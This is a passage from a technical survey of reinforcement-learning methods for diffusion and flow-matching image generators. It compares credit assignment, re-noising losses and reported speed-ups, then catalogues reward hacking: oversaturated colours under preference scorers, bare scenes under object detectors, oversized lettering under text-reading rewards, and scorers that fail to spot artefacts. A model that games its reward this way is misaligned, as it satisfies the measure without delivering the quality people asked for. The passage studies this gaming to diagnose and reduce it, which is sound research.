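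Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), a separate team, trained FLUX.1-dev on CLIP similarity with each method in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*. Both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO raised the model's GenEval score only from 0.66 to 0.67. Flow-GRPO's earlier rise to 0.95 came from training on GenEval's own checks, so the two results don't conflict. The small gains suggest that the algorithm contributes little to accuracy on a task unless the reward measures that task fairly directly.

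### One reward for every step

Like DDPO, both methods give every step of a trajectory the same advantage and rely on many samples to average out the errors. If the early steps produce a good composition and a late step adds a smudge, all of them receive the same advantage.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure how often the shared score is wrong by having a separate model, which judges half-finished images, rate individual steps for 400 prompts. Of the steps it rated better, 37 per cent belonged to the trajectory with the worse final reward, and of those it rated worse, 44 per cent belonged to the trajectory with the better one. They describe this as about half of all steps, close to McAllister and colleagues' rough estimate for step-by-step methods. The figures depend on this model, however, and Luo and colleagues doubt that such models judge noisy images accurately. Its errors would push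 both percentages towards 50.

### A separate reward for each step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, estimate what each step contributed by finishing the image from both sides of it. The deterministic sampler turns any latent into exactly one finished image, so a program can complete the image from x_t and from x_{t−1}, score both, and take the difference:

ΔR_t = r(image completed from x_{t−1}) − r(image completed from x_t)

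If the images completed from successive points score 0.50, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.70, the three steps between those points earn 0.12, −0.04 and 0.12. These gains add up to the difference between the final reward and the reward of the image the sampler would have made without added noise. GRPO then compares the gains across the group, separately at each step.

The step rewards revealed a flaw in Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. With a = 0.7, almost every random draw near the end of sampling made the image worse than the deterministic step would have, so the group contained almost no good examples to learn from. DenseGRPO adjusts the noise at each step, raising it while it improves the image about as often as it worsens it and lowering it otherwise.

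*CoCA* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra images. It measures how similar each latent is to the finished one and divides the final reward among the steps in proportion to how much each increases that similarity. If the cosine similarity goes from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the three steps get 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent of the reward. In practice, the method averages over windows of five steps because the similarity fluctuates.

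They argue that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the shares add up to the original reward. But their proof also requires each step's share to depend only on what happened up to that step, and the shares depend on the finished latent, which later steps affect. A step can also bring the latent closer to a bad image. So CoCA is better understood as a rule of thumb for which steps mattered than as an exact division of credit.

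Liao and colleagues report that DDPO with CoCA was 25 to 100 per cent more sample-efficient than competing methods, measured by the improvement per scored image. Adding CoCA to DanceGRPO raised the HPS v2 score (multiplied by 100) only from 37.13 to 37.20 when HPS v2 was the sole reward, but from 32.47 to 33.84 when HPS v2 and CLIP were joint rewards.

CoCA is among the few of these refinements that a rival team has tested. Deng and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared it with Flow-GRPO and DenseGRPO, using PickScore as the reward. The last three columns show results on DrawBench.

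| Method | PickScore | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.06 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.38 |
| Flow-GRPO with CoCA | 23.63 | 4.16 | 1.32 | 3.38 |
| DenseGRPO | 24.64 | 4.06 | 1.41 | 3.39 |

CoCA also beat Flow-GRPO when other researchers tested it, but only by one percentage point on each of the object and text tasks. DenseGRPO optimises its training reward more effectively than Flow-GRPO, but it is less certain that it makes better images. It has a clear lead in the reward it was trained on and a smaller one in ImageReward, but the two methods are nearly level on UnifiedReward, and DenseGRPO's images score lower on DeQA. Its GenEval model scores 0.97 against Flow-GRPO's 0.95, but its DeQA score is 3.83 against 4.01.

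The UnifiedReward scores also show that numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues reported 3.66 for the same Flow-GRPO model that scored 3.38 here. Deng and colleagues suspect that the scorer or the software that runs it was updated. The 0.28 difference is nearly as large as the 0.32 that Flow-GRPO gained over the original model in the new measurements.

Accurate step rewards also take more compute. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU-hours when DenseGRPO ran the deterministic sampler to the end for every latent, and 11 when it jumped to the finished image in one step. But the reward model scored the one-step images inaccurately, and training on those scores did worse than plain Flow-GRPO. Liao and colleagues saw a similar effect in diffusion models, where scoring one-step predictions gave an aesthetic score of 6.68, compared with 7.58 for CoCA.

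### Weighting steps by their timing

One can assume that some parts of the trajectory matter more than others instead of working out each step's contribution. Xue and colleagues trained an image version of HunyuanVideo on different subsets of steps and found that the first 30 per cent, where the noise is strongest, contributed the most. Training on those steps alone was still worse than training on all steps.

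Flow-GRPO's formulas instead give the late steps, which mostly refine details, the largest effect on the weights unless something counteracts this. For a given advantage and random draw z, the gradient with respect to the network's velocity is proportional to √Δ/σ_t. With equal steps, this is proportional to √((1 − t)/t), which is nine times as large at t = 0.1, late in sampling, as at t = 0.9.

TempFlow-GRPO (2025) introduced weights that depend on a step's place in the trajectory. Liao and colleagues tested a simple scheme of this kind within DanceGRPO, with weights that fall from the first step to the last according to a power p. Over 50 steps, the first step gets about seven times the weight of the last when p = 0.5, and about 350 times when p = 1.5. The milder setting slightly improved both HPS v2 and CLIP similarity, the stronger one did worse, and CoCA beat both. Liao and colleagues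 also found that the pattern of progress varied from prompt to prompt, which would limit any fixed schedule. They didn't test TempFlow-GRPO itself, so their results support moderate weighting but don't show how well that method's weights perform.

### Branches and chunks

TempFlow-GRPO also branches its trajectories. If several images share their first four steps and separate at the fifth, a difference in their rewards can't be due to the first four. Deng and colleagues object that TempFlow-GRPO still optimises each step with a score for a whole trajectory. A finished image also reflects every random choice after the split, so the comparison isolates the fifth step only if the later steps are deterministic.

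BranchGRPO samples the group as a tree, which saves computation because images share early steps. Generating sixteen images separately, with ten steps each, takes 160 sampling steps. Starting from one trajectory and splitting every branch in two after the second, fourth, sixth and eighth steps produces the same number of images in 62. However, these images are more alike than independent samples, so each adds less information.

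Luo and colleagues keep ordinary trajectories but treat several consecutive steps as one action, or chunk. The importance ratio for a chunk of n steps is the geometric mean of the single-step ratios:

ρ_chunk = (ρ_1·ρ_2·…·ρ_n)^(1/n)

Luo and colleagues' method, group chunking policy optimization (GCPO), places chunk boundaries where the latent's rate of change shifts, so steps that behave alike fall into the same chunk. Every chunk still gets the same final reward, but they argue that chunking smooths out errors in credit assignment.

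On the first update after sampling, however, all the ratios are 1, so chunks of equal size give exactly the same gradient as separate steps. Any benefit must come from later updates, where chunking keeps a single extreme step from triggering clipping on its own, or from unequal chunks. When chunks are unequal, a step in a short chunk counts for more than one in a long chunk, because the objective averages over chunks. Part of GCPO's gain may therefore come from another way of weighting steps by their timing.

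On FLUX.1-dev, GCPO scored 0.69 on GenEval, compared with 0.67 for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. On DPG, a benchmark of long and detailed prompts, it scored 86.6, compared with 85.1 and 85.2. An optional version that trains more often on the noisier chunks scored lower, at 0.67 and 85.1. GCPO's developers ran these comparisons, and the margins are small.

### Reusing old samples

GRPO discards each batch after its updates, including rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the best trajectory for a prompt in a buffer. When that prompt comes up again, the model generates G − 1 new images, and the stored trajectory completes the group. The method lowers the recorded rewards of old trajectories over time, so newer trajectories replace them.

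A stored trajectory comes from an earlier model, p_off, and its probabilities no longer match those of the model that generated the rest of the batch, p_old. Putting p_off into each step's importance ratio would make clipping measure the distance from a model many updates ago, and over 40 per cent of the stored samples would be clipped away. OP-GRPO leaves the ordinary ratios alone and multiplies the sample's whole contribution by

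w = ∏_t p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)/p_off(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

With this correction, clipping affects only 11.8 per cent of them. DDPO avoided products over the whole trajectory because their variance is high. The factors that add the most variance come from the last steps, where σ_t approaches zero and a tiny shift in the mean greatly changes the log-probability. OP-GRPO therefore removes those steps from the stored trajectories.

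The weight corrects for the stored samples having come from an older model, but not for how the buffer selects them. The formula assumes random draws from p_off, whereas the buffer keeps the best of 24 draws, so the stored samples still bias the gradient. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2 per cent of the training steps on average. They tested it on the three tasks with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and on text rendering in a video model. Nearly all the images in every batch are still new, so the saving comes from learning more per step.

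## Training on re-noised images instead of sampling paths, from late 2025

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adjust the probability of each sampling step, so they need a random sampler and a record of every latent it passes through. Two methods from September 2025 need only the finished images and their scores. They add fresh noise to the images, as in ordinary training, and use the scores to decide whether the usual loss should pull the model towards an image or push it away.

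### DiffusionNFT, one round at a time

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed *DiffusionNFT* (negative-aware fine-tuning) to work with any sampler and without guidance, because guidance complicates training. Each round starts by generating 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The sampler can be deterministic because training doesn't depend on how the images were made.

The program then turns each reward r into an advantage A and a weight q:

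A = clip((r − r̄)/Z, −1, 1)

q = (1 + A)/2

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt and Z is a scale, such as the standard deviation of all the rewards. An average image gets q = 0.5, and an image at least Z above average gets q = 1.

Now imagine sorting the images into a good pile and a bad pile, with q as the probability that an image lands in the good one. A model trained only on the good pile would predict a velocity v_good at each noisy latent x_t, and one trained on the bad pile would predict v_bad. The old model's velocity is a weighted average of the two:

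v_old = α·v_good + (1 − α)·v_bad

where α is the chance that x_t came from an image in the good pile. The direction from v_bad through v_old to v_good is therefore the direction of improvement.

Nobody has to train these two models. DiffusionNFT defines stand-ins for them on either side of the old model, using the network being trained, v_θ:

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

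Finally, the program mixes each image x_0 with fresh noise x_1 to get x_t, computes the true velocity u = x_1 − x_0, and minimises

L = E[q·‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − q)·‖v⁻ − u‖²]

Training mostly fits v⁺ to good images and v⁻ to bad ones. Since v⁻ is the mirror image of v⁺, fitting v⁻ to a bad image moves v_θ away from that image.

Expanding the squares makes this easier to see. Up to a constant factor, the gradient with respect to v_θ is

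β·(v_θ − v_old) − A·(u − v_old)

The first term keeps the prediction close to the old model's, while the second moves it towards a good image and away from a bad one. For a single image, the two terms balance at a target of v_old + (A/β)·(u − v_old). If v_old is 0.5, u is 0.9 and β is 1, a good image with A = 0.5 gives a target of 0.7, and a bad one with A = −0.5 gives 0.3. With β = 0.1, the good image's target would be 2.5, so a small β makes training faster and riskier. Zheng and colleagues set β to 1 or 0.1.

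The loss contains no step probabilities because it doesn't use sampling steps. The program makes x_t by adding noise to an image, so the correct velocity is known exactly, and the reward only sets the weight of a squared error. The loss also has no importance ratio, because the terms in v_old account for the images having come from a different model.

That model lags behind the trained one because, after each round, its weights become a mixture of their old values and the trained model's weights. When Zheng and colleagues kept none of the old values, reward rose quickly and then training collapsed. Mixtures with 90 per cent old weights were stable but slow to train, so they usually started with almost no old weights and gradually raised the share to 50 per cent.

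### What DDPO's objective trains the network to predict

In *Advantage Weighted Matching*, Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar loss by analysing DDPO. (DanceGRPO's lead author is a different Xue.) The mean of a sampling step from x_t to a slightly cleaner latent x_s depends linearly on the predicted velocity, so making the step more probable amounts to denoising x_t with x_s as the target, instead of the clean image x_0 used in ordinary training.

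On average the two targets agree, but the noisier one varies more. For the gradient of the log density, which is equivalent to the velocity, the extra variance per latent number is

κ = (1 − t)²·s² / (t²·(t²·(1 − s)² − s²·(1 − t)²))

At t = 0.5, κ is 3.2 for a step of 0.1 and 18 for a step of 0.025. κ is zero when s = 0, where the target is the clean image. Given x_t and the finished image, the position of x_s between them is random and carries no further information about the reward. DDPO's target includes this random variation, which the clean target averages out.

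Xue and colleagues measured the variance at one high noise level on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found 597 for the clean target and 890,747 for the noisy one. Ordinary training with noisy targets also took longer to reach a given image quality. These tests involved no reward, so they don't show how much faster reinforcement learning becomes. The equivalence assumes infinitely small steps and a sampler with a noise variance of 2t/(1 − t), about four times Flow-GRPO's.

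Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) uses the clean target:

L = E[A·‖v_θ − u‖² + β·w(t)·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for deviating from a reference model, and w(t) weights the noise levels. When training makes several updates on one batch, AWM estimates the importance ratio from the change in the denoising loss, which it uses as a proxy for the negative log-probability of the whole image.

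AWM can give bad images negative weights, whereas reward-weighted regression gives every image a positive weight and so still trains the model slightly toward the worst ones. For the first update from fresh images, when v_θ equals v_old, AWM's reward term has the same gradient as DiffusionNFT's loss, up to a constant and the weighting of noise levels. Once the model has moved, AWM's push away from a bad image grows as the model's prediction gets farther from that image's target, so the penalty has to restrain it. DiffusionNFT's push stays constant, while its pull back toward v_old strengthens as the model moves away.

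### Are the speed-ups like for like?

Both papers report large speed-ups over Flow-GRPO. The table covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiffusionNFT's figures compare elapsed time, and AWM's compare GPU-hours.

| Method | Reward | Sampling steps in training | Guidance scale | Claimed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | Four tasks, separately | 10 | None | 3 to 25 times |
| AWM, main set-up | GenEval | 14 | None | 16.5 times |
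| AWM, main set-up | Text | 14 | None | 19.1 times |
| AWM, main set-up | PickScore | 14 | None | 34.7 times |
| AWM, earlier set-up | GenEval | 20 | 4.5 | 8.0 times |
| AWM, earlier set-up | Text | 20 | 4.5 | 23.6 times |
| AWM, earlier set-up | PickScore | 20 | 4.5 | 10.5 times |

On FLUX.1-dev, AWM's speed-ups were 8.5 times for text and 6.8 times for PickScore. The paper lists identical FLUX figures under both set-ups, so it is unclear which one produced them.

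The most obvious difference between DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO is guidance. DiffusionNFT's headline result is a rise in GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 iterations, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after more than 5,000. The original model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it, so much of the rise restores what guidance had provided. Flow-GRPO's published model also used guidance, which adds computation.

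An appendix to the DiffusionNFT paper compares the two methods more fairly by starting both from the model without guidance. The last two columns show scores that neither method trained on.

| Training run | Iterations | Score on training task | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | – | – | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.248 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
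| Text, Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.257 | 0.31 |
| Text, DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.97 | 0.246 | 0.37 |
| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 23.62 | 0.295 | 1.17 |
| PickScore, DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 24.03 | 0.315 | 1.29 |

DiffusionNFT needed between half and about a seventh as many iterations as Flow-GRPO and finished with a slightly higher score each time. This is a clear advantage, though iterations may take different amounts of time in the two methods. Flow-GRPO also did well on these tasks without guidance.

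AWM's PickScore speed-up falls from 34.7 times to 10.5 times in its earlier set-up, which is closer to Flow-GRPO than its main one is. Xue and colleagues say the earlier set-up's sampling exactly matches the Flow-GRPO paper's, but they used 20 steps, while Flow-GRPO trained on images made in 10. They also trained on each image at only four noise levels. In the timings by McAllister and colleagues, model updates accounted for most of Flow-GRPO's computation, so using fewer noise levels would save time even if the variance stayed the same.

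AWM also uses a different penalty from Flow-GRPO. Its main set-up penalises drift from a moving average of the model being trained, so nothing ties the model to the original. Flow-GRPO's penalty slowed its training, so some of AWM's speed may come from giving up protection against drifting from the original model. The evidence supports a real speed-up, but the largest multiples reflect several changes combined.

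### One gradient, two estimates

In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (August 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (unconnected with ImageReward's Xu) attribute the gap to a difference in variance. They start from the KL-penalised reward and compare whole continuous sampling paths. A single path has no usable density, but the ratio of its probabilities under two models has an exact formula if both samplers add the same amount of noise.

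The key quantity is the expected advantage of an image completed from a given noisy latent:

V_t(x) = E[A | x_t = x]

Its gradient ∇V_t gives the small change in the latent that would most increase the expected advantage. In this account, Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT all adjust the velocity so that sampling moves further in that direction. They estimate the gradient differently. Flow-GRPO uses the random draw z that the sampler added at a step of size Δ:

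∇V_t ≈ A·√((1 − t)/(2·η·t·Δ))·z

where η is the noise level, with 1 for the full-noise sampler. If an image turned out well, the direction of z counts as good. AWM and DiffusionNFT use the finished image:

∇V_t ≈ −((1 − t)/t)·A·(u − v_old)

Under the theory's assumptions, both estimates have the same average, but the one from the finished image has lower variance. The trained model has to stay close to the model that made the images, and the finished-image estimate also assumes full-noise sampling and an accurate v_old.

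Xu and colleagues report that reducing the variance closes the efficiency gap between Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT in tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image. If so, the newer methods learn faster because they estimate the same gradient with less variance, not because they follow a different principle. Their framework also covers DanceGRPO, TempFlow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard. *Reward Score Matching* (April 2026) had already proposed another common framework, which includes Adjoint Matching.

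Existing methods estimate ∇V_t from one image at a time. In the August paper, Xu and colleagues reduce the variance of this estimate further by using the whole group of images for a prompt. They also recommend weights that stay bounded at every noise level, unlike the factor (1 − t)/t that the theory produces for a full-noise sampler, which is 1 at t = 0.5 but 99 at t = 0.01. The recommendation is consistent with earlier experiments, in which DiffusionNFT collapsed when the loss gave more weight to nearly clean images, and AWM worked better with w(t) = t than with equal weights.

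### What the later variants change

Reinforce Adjoint Matching builds on *Adjoint Matching* (2024), whose corrections start from the gradient of the reward (*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, 2026). The newer method's name suggests that it replaces this gradient with a REINFORCE-style estimate from reward values, which the formulas above show is possible. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) lists RAM, apparently this method, as having a linear objective with no unique target. A linear loss pushes the model equally hard however far it has moved, so a penalty or small updates must limit how far it moves.

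*When Anchors Shift the Target* also changes the target that good images pull the model toward. In the earlier example, DiffusionNFT's target for a good image with A = 0.5 lay halfway between the old prediction and the image's velocity. With AWM at β = 1 and equal time weights, it would lie only a third of the way from the reference to that velocity. The paper attributes this to the moving reference models, which keep bad images from pushing too hard but also hold back the good ones. Its remedy, advantage-gated adaptation, uses A·(u − v_θ) as the update for good images, so the advantage sets how strongly the model fits an image without shifting the target. The method handles bad images separately and adds a term tied to the frozen original model. All these rules agree until the model moves from its reference, so any benefit should appear mainly later in training, or when sampling lags behind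 training.

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) addresses the baseline. Subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't bias an ordinary policy gradient, but with a weighted denoising loss it adds

−2b·(v_θ − ū)

to the gradient with respect to v_θ, where ū is the average velocity of the sampled images at that latent. This vanishes only if the network already predicts ū, which it may not do if the images came from an older model, a guided sampler or one with few steps. The new method takes the limit of an earlier one, Trajectory Distribution Matching, as the time interval shrinks to zero. Its developers claim that the baseline then drops out exactly even when the sampled images come from a different generator.

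*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) applies DiffusionNFT's approach to generators that predict an average velocity. *DiffusionART* (2026) is notable for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a mix of rewards (GenEval, CLIP similarity, PickScore and HPS v2). It illustrates the result with selected before-and-after pictures for prompts such as "a photo of three suitcases", but these can't show whether combining the rewards prevented reward hacking.

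### Policy gradient or regression?

The developers of these methods disagree about what to call them. Zheng and colleagues present DiffusionNFT as a supervised alternative to policy gradients, and *MeanFlowNFT* repeats that description. Xue and colleagues call AWM a policy-gradient method, as *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) had done for a similar idea two months earlier. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* describes the existing methods as reward-weighted regression with signed weights, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls them regression-based.

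The disagreement is partly about the form of the loss and partly about when the equivalence holds. The weighted denoising loss estimates a policy gradient on the first update from fresh images, subject to the assumptions above. DiffusionNFT deliberately samples from a lagging model and uses no importance ratio, so most of its updates are better described as regression towards an improved version of the lagging model. AWM's main set-up samples from the current model and makes one update per batch, so the policy-gradient description fits it better.

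Even policy gradients and reward gradients are less distinct than they appear. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO's update approximates the gradient of the reward through one sampling step, with the rest of the path held fixed. Flow-GRPO estimates that gradient by correlating random noise with the scores.

### Stability and reward hacking

Training on finished images removes the mismatch between a random sampler in training and a deterministic one at inference, but it also makes the quality of those images more important. Flow-GRPO can work with blurry ten-step images because it uses only their ranking, whereas here the images are part of the training target. A flaw shared by a whole group should largely cancel because the advantages sum to roughly zero, but a loss that used only the good images would train the model to reproduce the flaw.

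This may be one reason DiffusionNFT's rewards collapsed almost immediately when Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad images. The collapse surprised them, because training only on the best samples works well for language models. But RAFT, which also trains only on its best images, had diverged in the large comparison of 2024.

DiffusionNFT reached higher rewards when trained on images from deterministic samplers than on images from random ones, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to noise. For AWM, the two kinds of sampler performed almost equally on text and ImageReward. DiffusionNFT was also unstable when trained on text. Its reward came close to the maximum within 100 iterations, and Zheng and colleagues had to make the sampling model follow the trained model much more slowly.

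Training on re-noised images does not correct a flawed reward. In the comparison without guidance, models trained on GenEval or text rendering scored lower on HPS v2.1 and ImageReward than the original model with guidance, whichever method was used. The models trained on text rendering scored 0.31 and 0.37 on ImageReward, even though Zheng and colleagues turned guidance back on for that measurement. Training on PickScore raised both HPS v2.1 and ImageReward, but object accuracy on GenEval was 0.53 for DiffusionNFT and 0.54 for Flow-GRPO, compared with 0.63 for the original with guidance. The declines were about as large with DiffusionNFT as with Flow-GRPO, but DiffusionNFT reached them in fewer iterations.

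Training on several rewards gave better results. Zheng and colleagues alternated between preference scores, object checks and text checks, and the final model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on the text check. Its score on ImageReward, which they didn't train on, rose to 1.49, and its UnifiedReward score was 3.49, up from 3.03 for the original model with guidance. ImageReward and two of the training scorers were trained on human preferences, so they may make some of the same errors.

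Neither original paper had people judge the images. AWM's evidence that training preserved image quality is mainly sample pictures, including sets from four starting noises that still look different after 600 updates. Both methods can drift far from the original model, because the spring term in DiffusionNFT and the penalty in AWM's main set-up pull the model toward references that change during training. Advantage-gated adaptation restores a fixed reference, and data-regularised training uses real images for a similar purpose.

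## What reward hacking looks like in images, 2025–2026

In 2023, a model trained with DDPO learned to write garbled numbers over pictures of turtles, which raised its counting reward but was obvious. Newer generators produce good enough images that the damage is often harder to see. It tends to appear in whatever the scorer doesn't measure, so it varies with the reward.

### Preference scorers and saturated colour

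In the experiments that motivated Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2. Around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated, while the score kept rising. When they trained on UnifiedReward instead, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style. This difference suggests that the style came from the scorer and not from reinforcement learning in general.

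If people usually choose the more colourful of two images, a preference scorer can fit their choices by giving more saturated images higher scores. To learn when saturation becomes excessive, it would need examples of garish images that people rejected, and a dataset made with ordinary generators has few of them. In a survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues write that the Bradley–Terry loss fits differences within pairs and may ignore how images are distributed overall, which leaves room for superficial shortcuts. They add that smaller reward models are especially easy to exploit, and that a single score for the whole image does little to penalise a local distortion.

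HPS v2 also gave the images in a group more similar scores than UnifiedReward did. GRPO magnifies such small differences, which may be why the HPS v2 run failed sooner. But the scorers also differ in size and training data, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

Preference training can also make a model leave out things the prompt asked for. A vivid picture with a missing object may outscore a dull one that includes everything. DanceGRPO's FLUX.1-dev model, for example, did worse on GenEval's object checks after training on HPS v2.1 alone.

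### Object detectors and bare scenes

In the GDRO paper, Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on GenEval's object checks. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.89, but many images came to look almost like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to one another.

An object detector works best when each object is large, complete and clearly separated from its surroundings. Removing the background therefore makes an image more likely to pass GenEval's check, and it carries no penalty because the check covers only the requested objects, colours and positions. GenEval's prompts typically specify "a photo of" something, but the check does not test whether the result looks like a photograph.

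### Text readers and giant lettering

Training the same generator on a text-reading reward made the lettering larger and bolder and turned it to face the viewer. Other parts of the scene shrank or disappeared. In one example, a map became a giant banner with no map features.

In another example of how the reward encourages this, a model trained with GDRO produced lettering that people could read correctly, but the software gave it only 0.50 because it was so slanted. Flow-GRPO's version had large, straight letters and scored 1.0. The characters have to be legible to the software, but the reward doesn't depend on how much of the picture they cover.

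GDRO, which stands for group-level direct reward optimization, extends Diffusion-DPO from pairs of images to groups. It trains on images that the original model generated in advance. For each image in a group, it computes

s_i = −β·(‖u − v_θ‖² − ‖u − v_ref‖²)

where u is the true velocity for that image at a randomly chosen noise level, and v_θ and v_ref are the predictions of the trained model and the reference model. The value is positive when the trained model predicts better than the reference model. GDRO then converts these values and the rewards r_i into shares:

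p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

q_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

Training minimises −Σ_i q_i·log p_i, which pushes the model's shares p_i towards the target shares q_i set by the rewards. With τ = 0.05, the setting in the main experiments, rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 give target shares of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. The method then removes the best image and repeats the comparison on the rest, down to the last pair. Like the DPO loss, this loss can fall even if the model gets worse at every image, so GDRO adds the ordinary training loss on the best image in each group.

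In the user study from the comparison with language models, GDRO and an early Flow-GRPO checkpoint both had a text score of 0.87. GDRO's images won 34 per cent of the votes for general quality, about the same as the original model's, but the early Flow-GRPO checkpoint's won only 18 per cent. Together with a later checkpoint, which had a text score of 0.95, Flow-GRPO won 26 per cent, so vote splitting between the two checkpoints doesn't fully explain the gap.

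So images with the same automatic score can differ greatly in quality. GDRO may have avoided the giant lettering because it learned only from the original model's images. Flow-GRPO keeps generating new images, so if the lettering grows slightly in one round, the next round can enlarge it further. GDRO can still exploit the reward. When Wang and colleagues halved β on the text task, the score reached 0.85 within 100 steps, but the images had visible stripes and much lower quality.

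### One generator under four rewards

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published a systematic comparison of rewards on a single generator, Janus-Pro. It is not a diffusion model: it generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text. They trained it with four reward settings:

- HPS, the human preference score;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds objects from their names;
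- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps and was tracked throughout on eight metrics: HPS, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA, Grounding DINO, ORM, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, another measure of prompt match.

Training mostly improved the metrics closest to the reward. When Grounding DINO or ORM was the reward, its score rose but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. When HPS was the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose but object accuracy and prompt match fell. Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the colours were still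 oversaturated.

The images had the same faults as those from FLUX.1-dev. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistic colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four settings also produced structural errors, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues consider these broken structures a universal form of reward hacking. But if a scorer doesn't detect them, training may just leave the generator's existing mistakes in place. The researchers' training curves are consistent with this explanation, since they emphasise that no reward meaningfully reduced artefacts, rather than that artefacts became more common.

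### Can scorers recognise a broken image?

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for a single prompt. People had labelled one image in each pair as having artefacts and the other as clean. A scorer got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. MANIQA, in the first row, is a network that rates image quality without using the prompt.

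| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

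With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 0.43 and 0.57. DeQA and HPS therefore did no better than chance. MANIQA and the LAION predictor did worse than chance, so training on either could favour flawed images, at least of the kinds tested.

Grounding DINO and ORM gave equal scores to most pairs of clean and flawed images. A tie gives GRPO no signal to make the clean image more likely than the flawed one. When they scored the two images differently, they were right about three-quarters of the time. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", Grounding DINO gave both images 0.9. HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, and ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.00.

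These results are about the scorers, so they also apply to diffusion and flow-matching models trained on the same rewards if those models make similar mistakes. The number of steps before the HPS run collapsed is specific to Janus-Pro and its training settings. The link between each reward and the look it produces is better supported, because similar faults appeared in FLUX.1-dev.

### What ArtifactReward changes

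ArtifactReward, the best scorer in the test, uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer a question about each image. The first version of the question was whether the image contained unrealistic artefacts. An automated procedure then found labelled images that the model had judged wrongly, generated criticisms of the question, and rewrote it. The procedure kept the rewrites that made the correct answers most probable, and repeated these steps. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors as artefacts to look for, but excludes deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no".

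This required only about 200 labelled images and no change to the model's weights. If those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is an overestimate. WISE, a separate benchmark, is a better test of whether ArtifactReward helps in training. Its prompts require world knowledge, such as knowing that mooncakes are a traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and GPT-4o grades the images. The table shows the realism grades with and without ArtifactReward for Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

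| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

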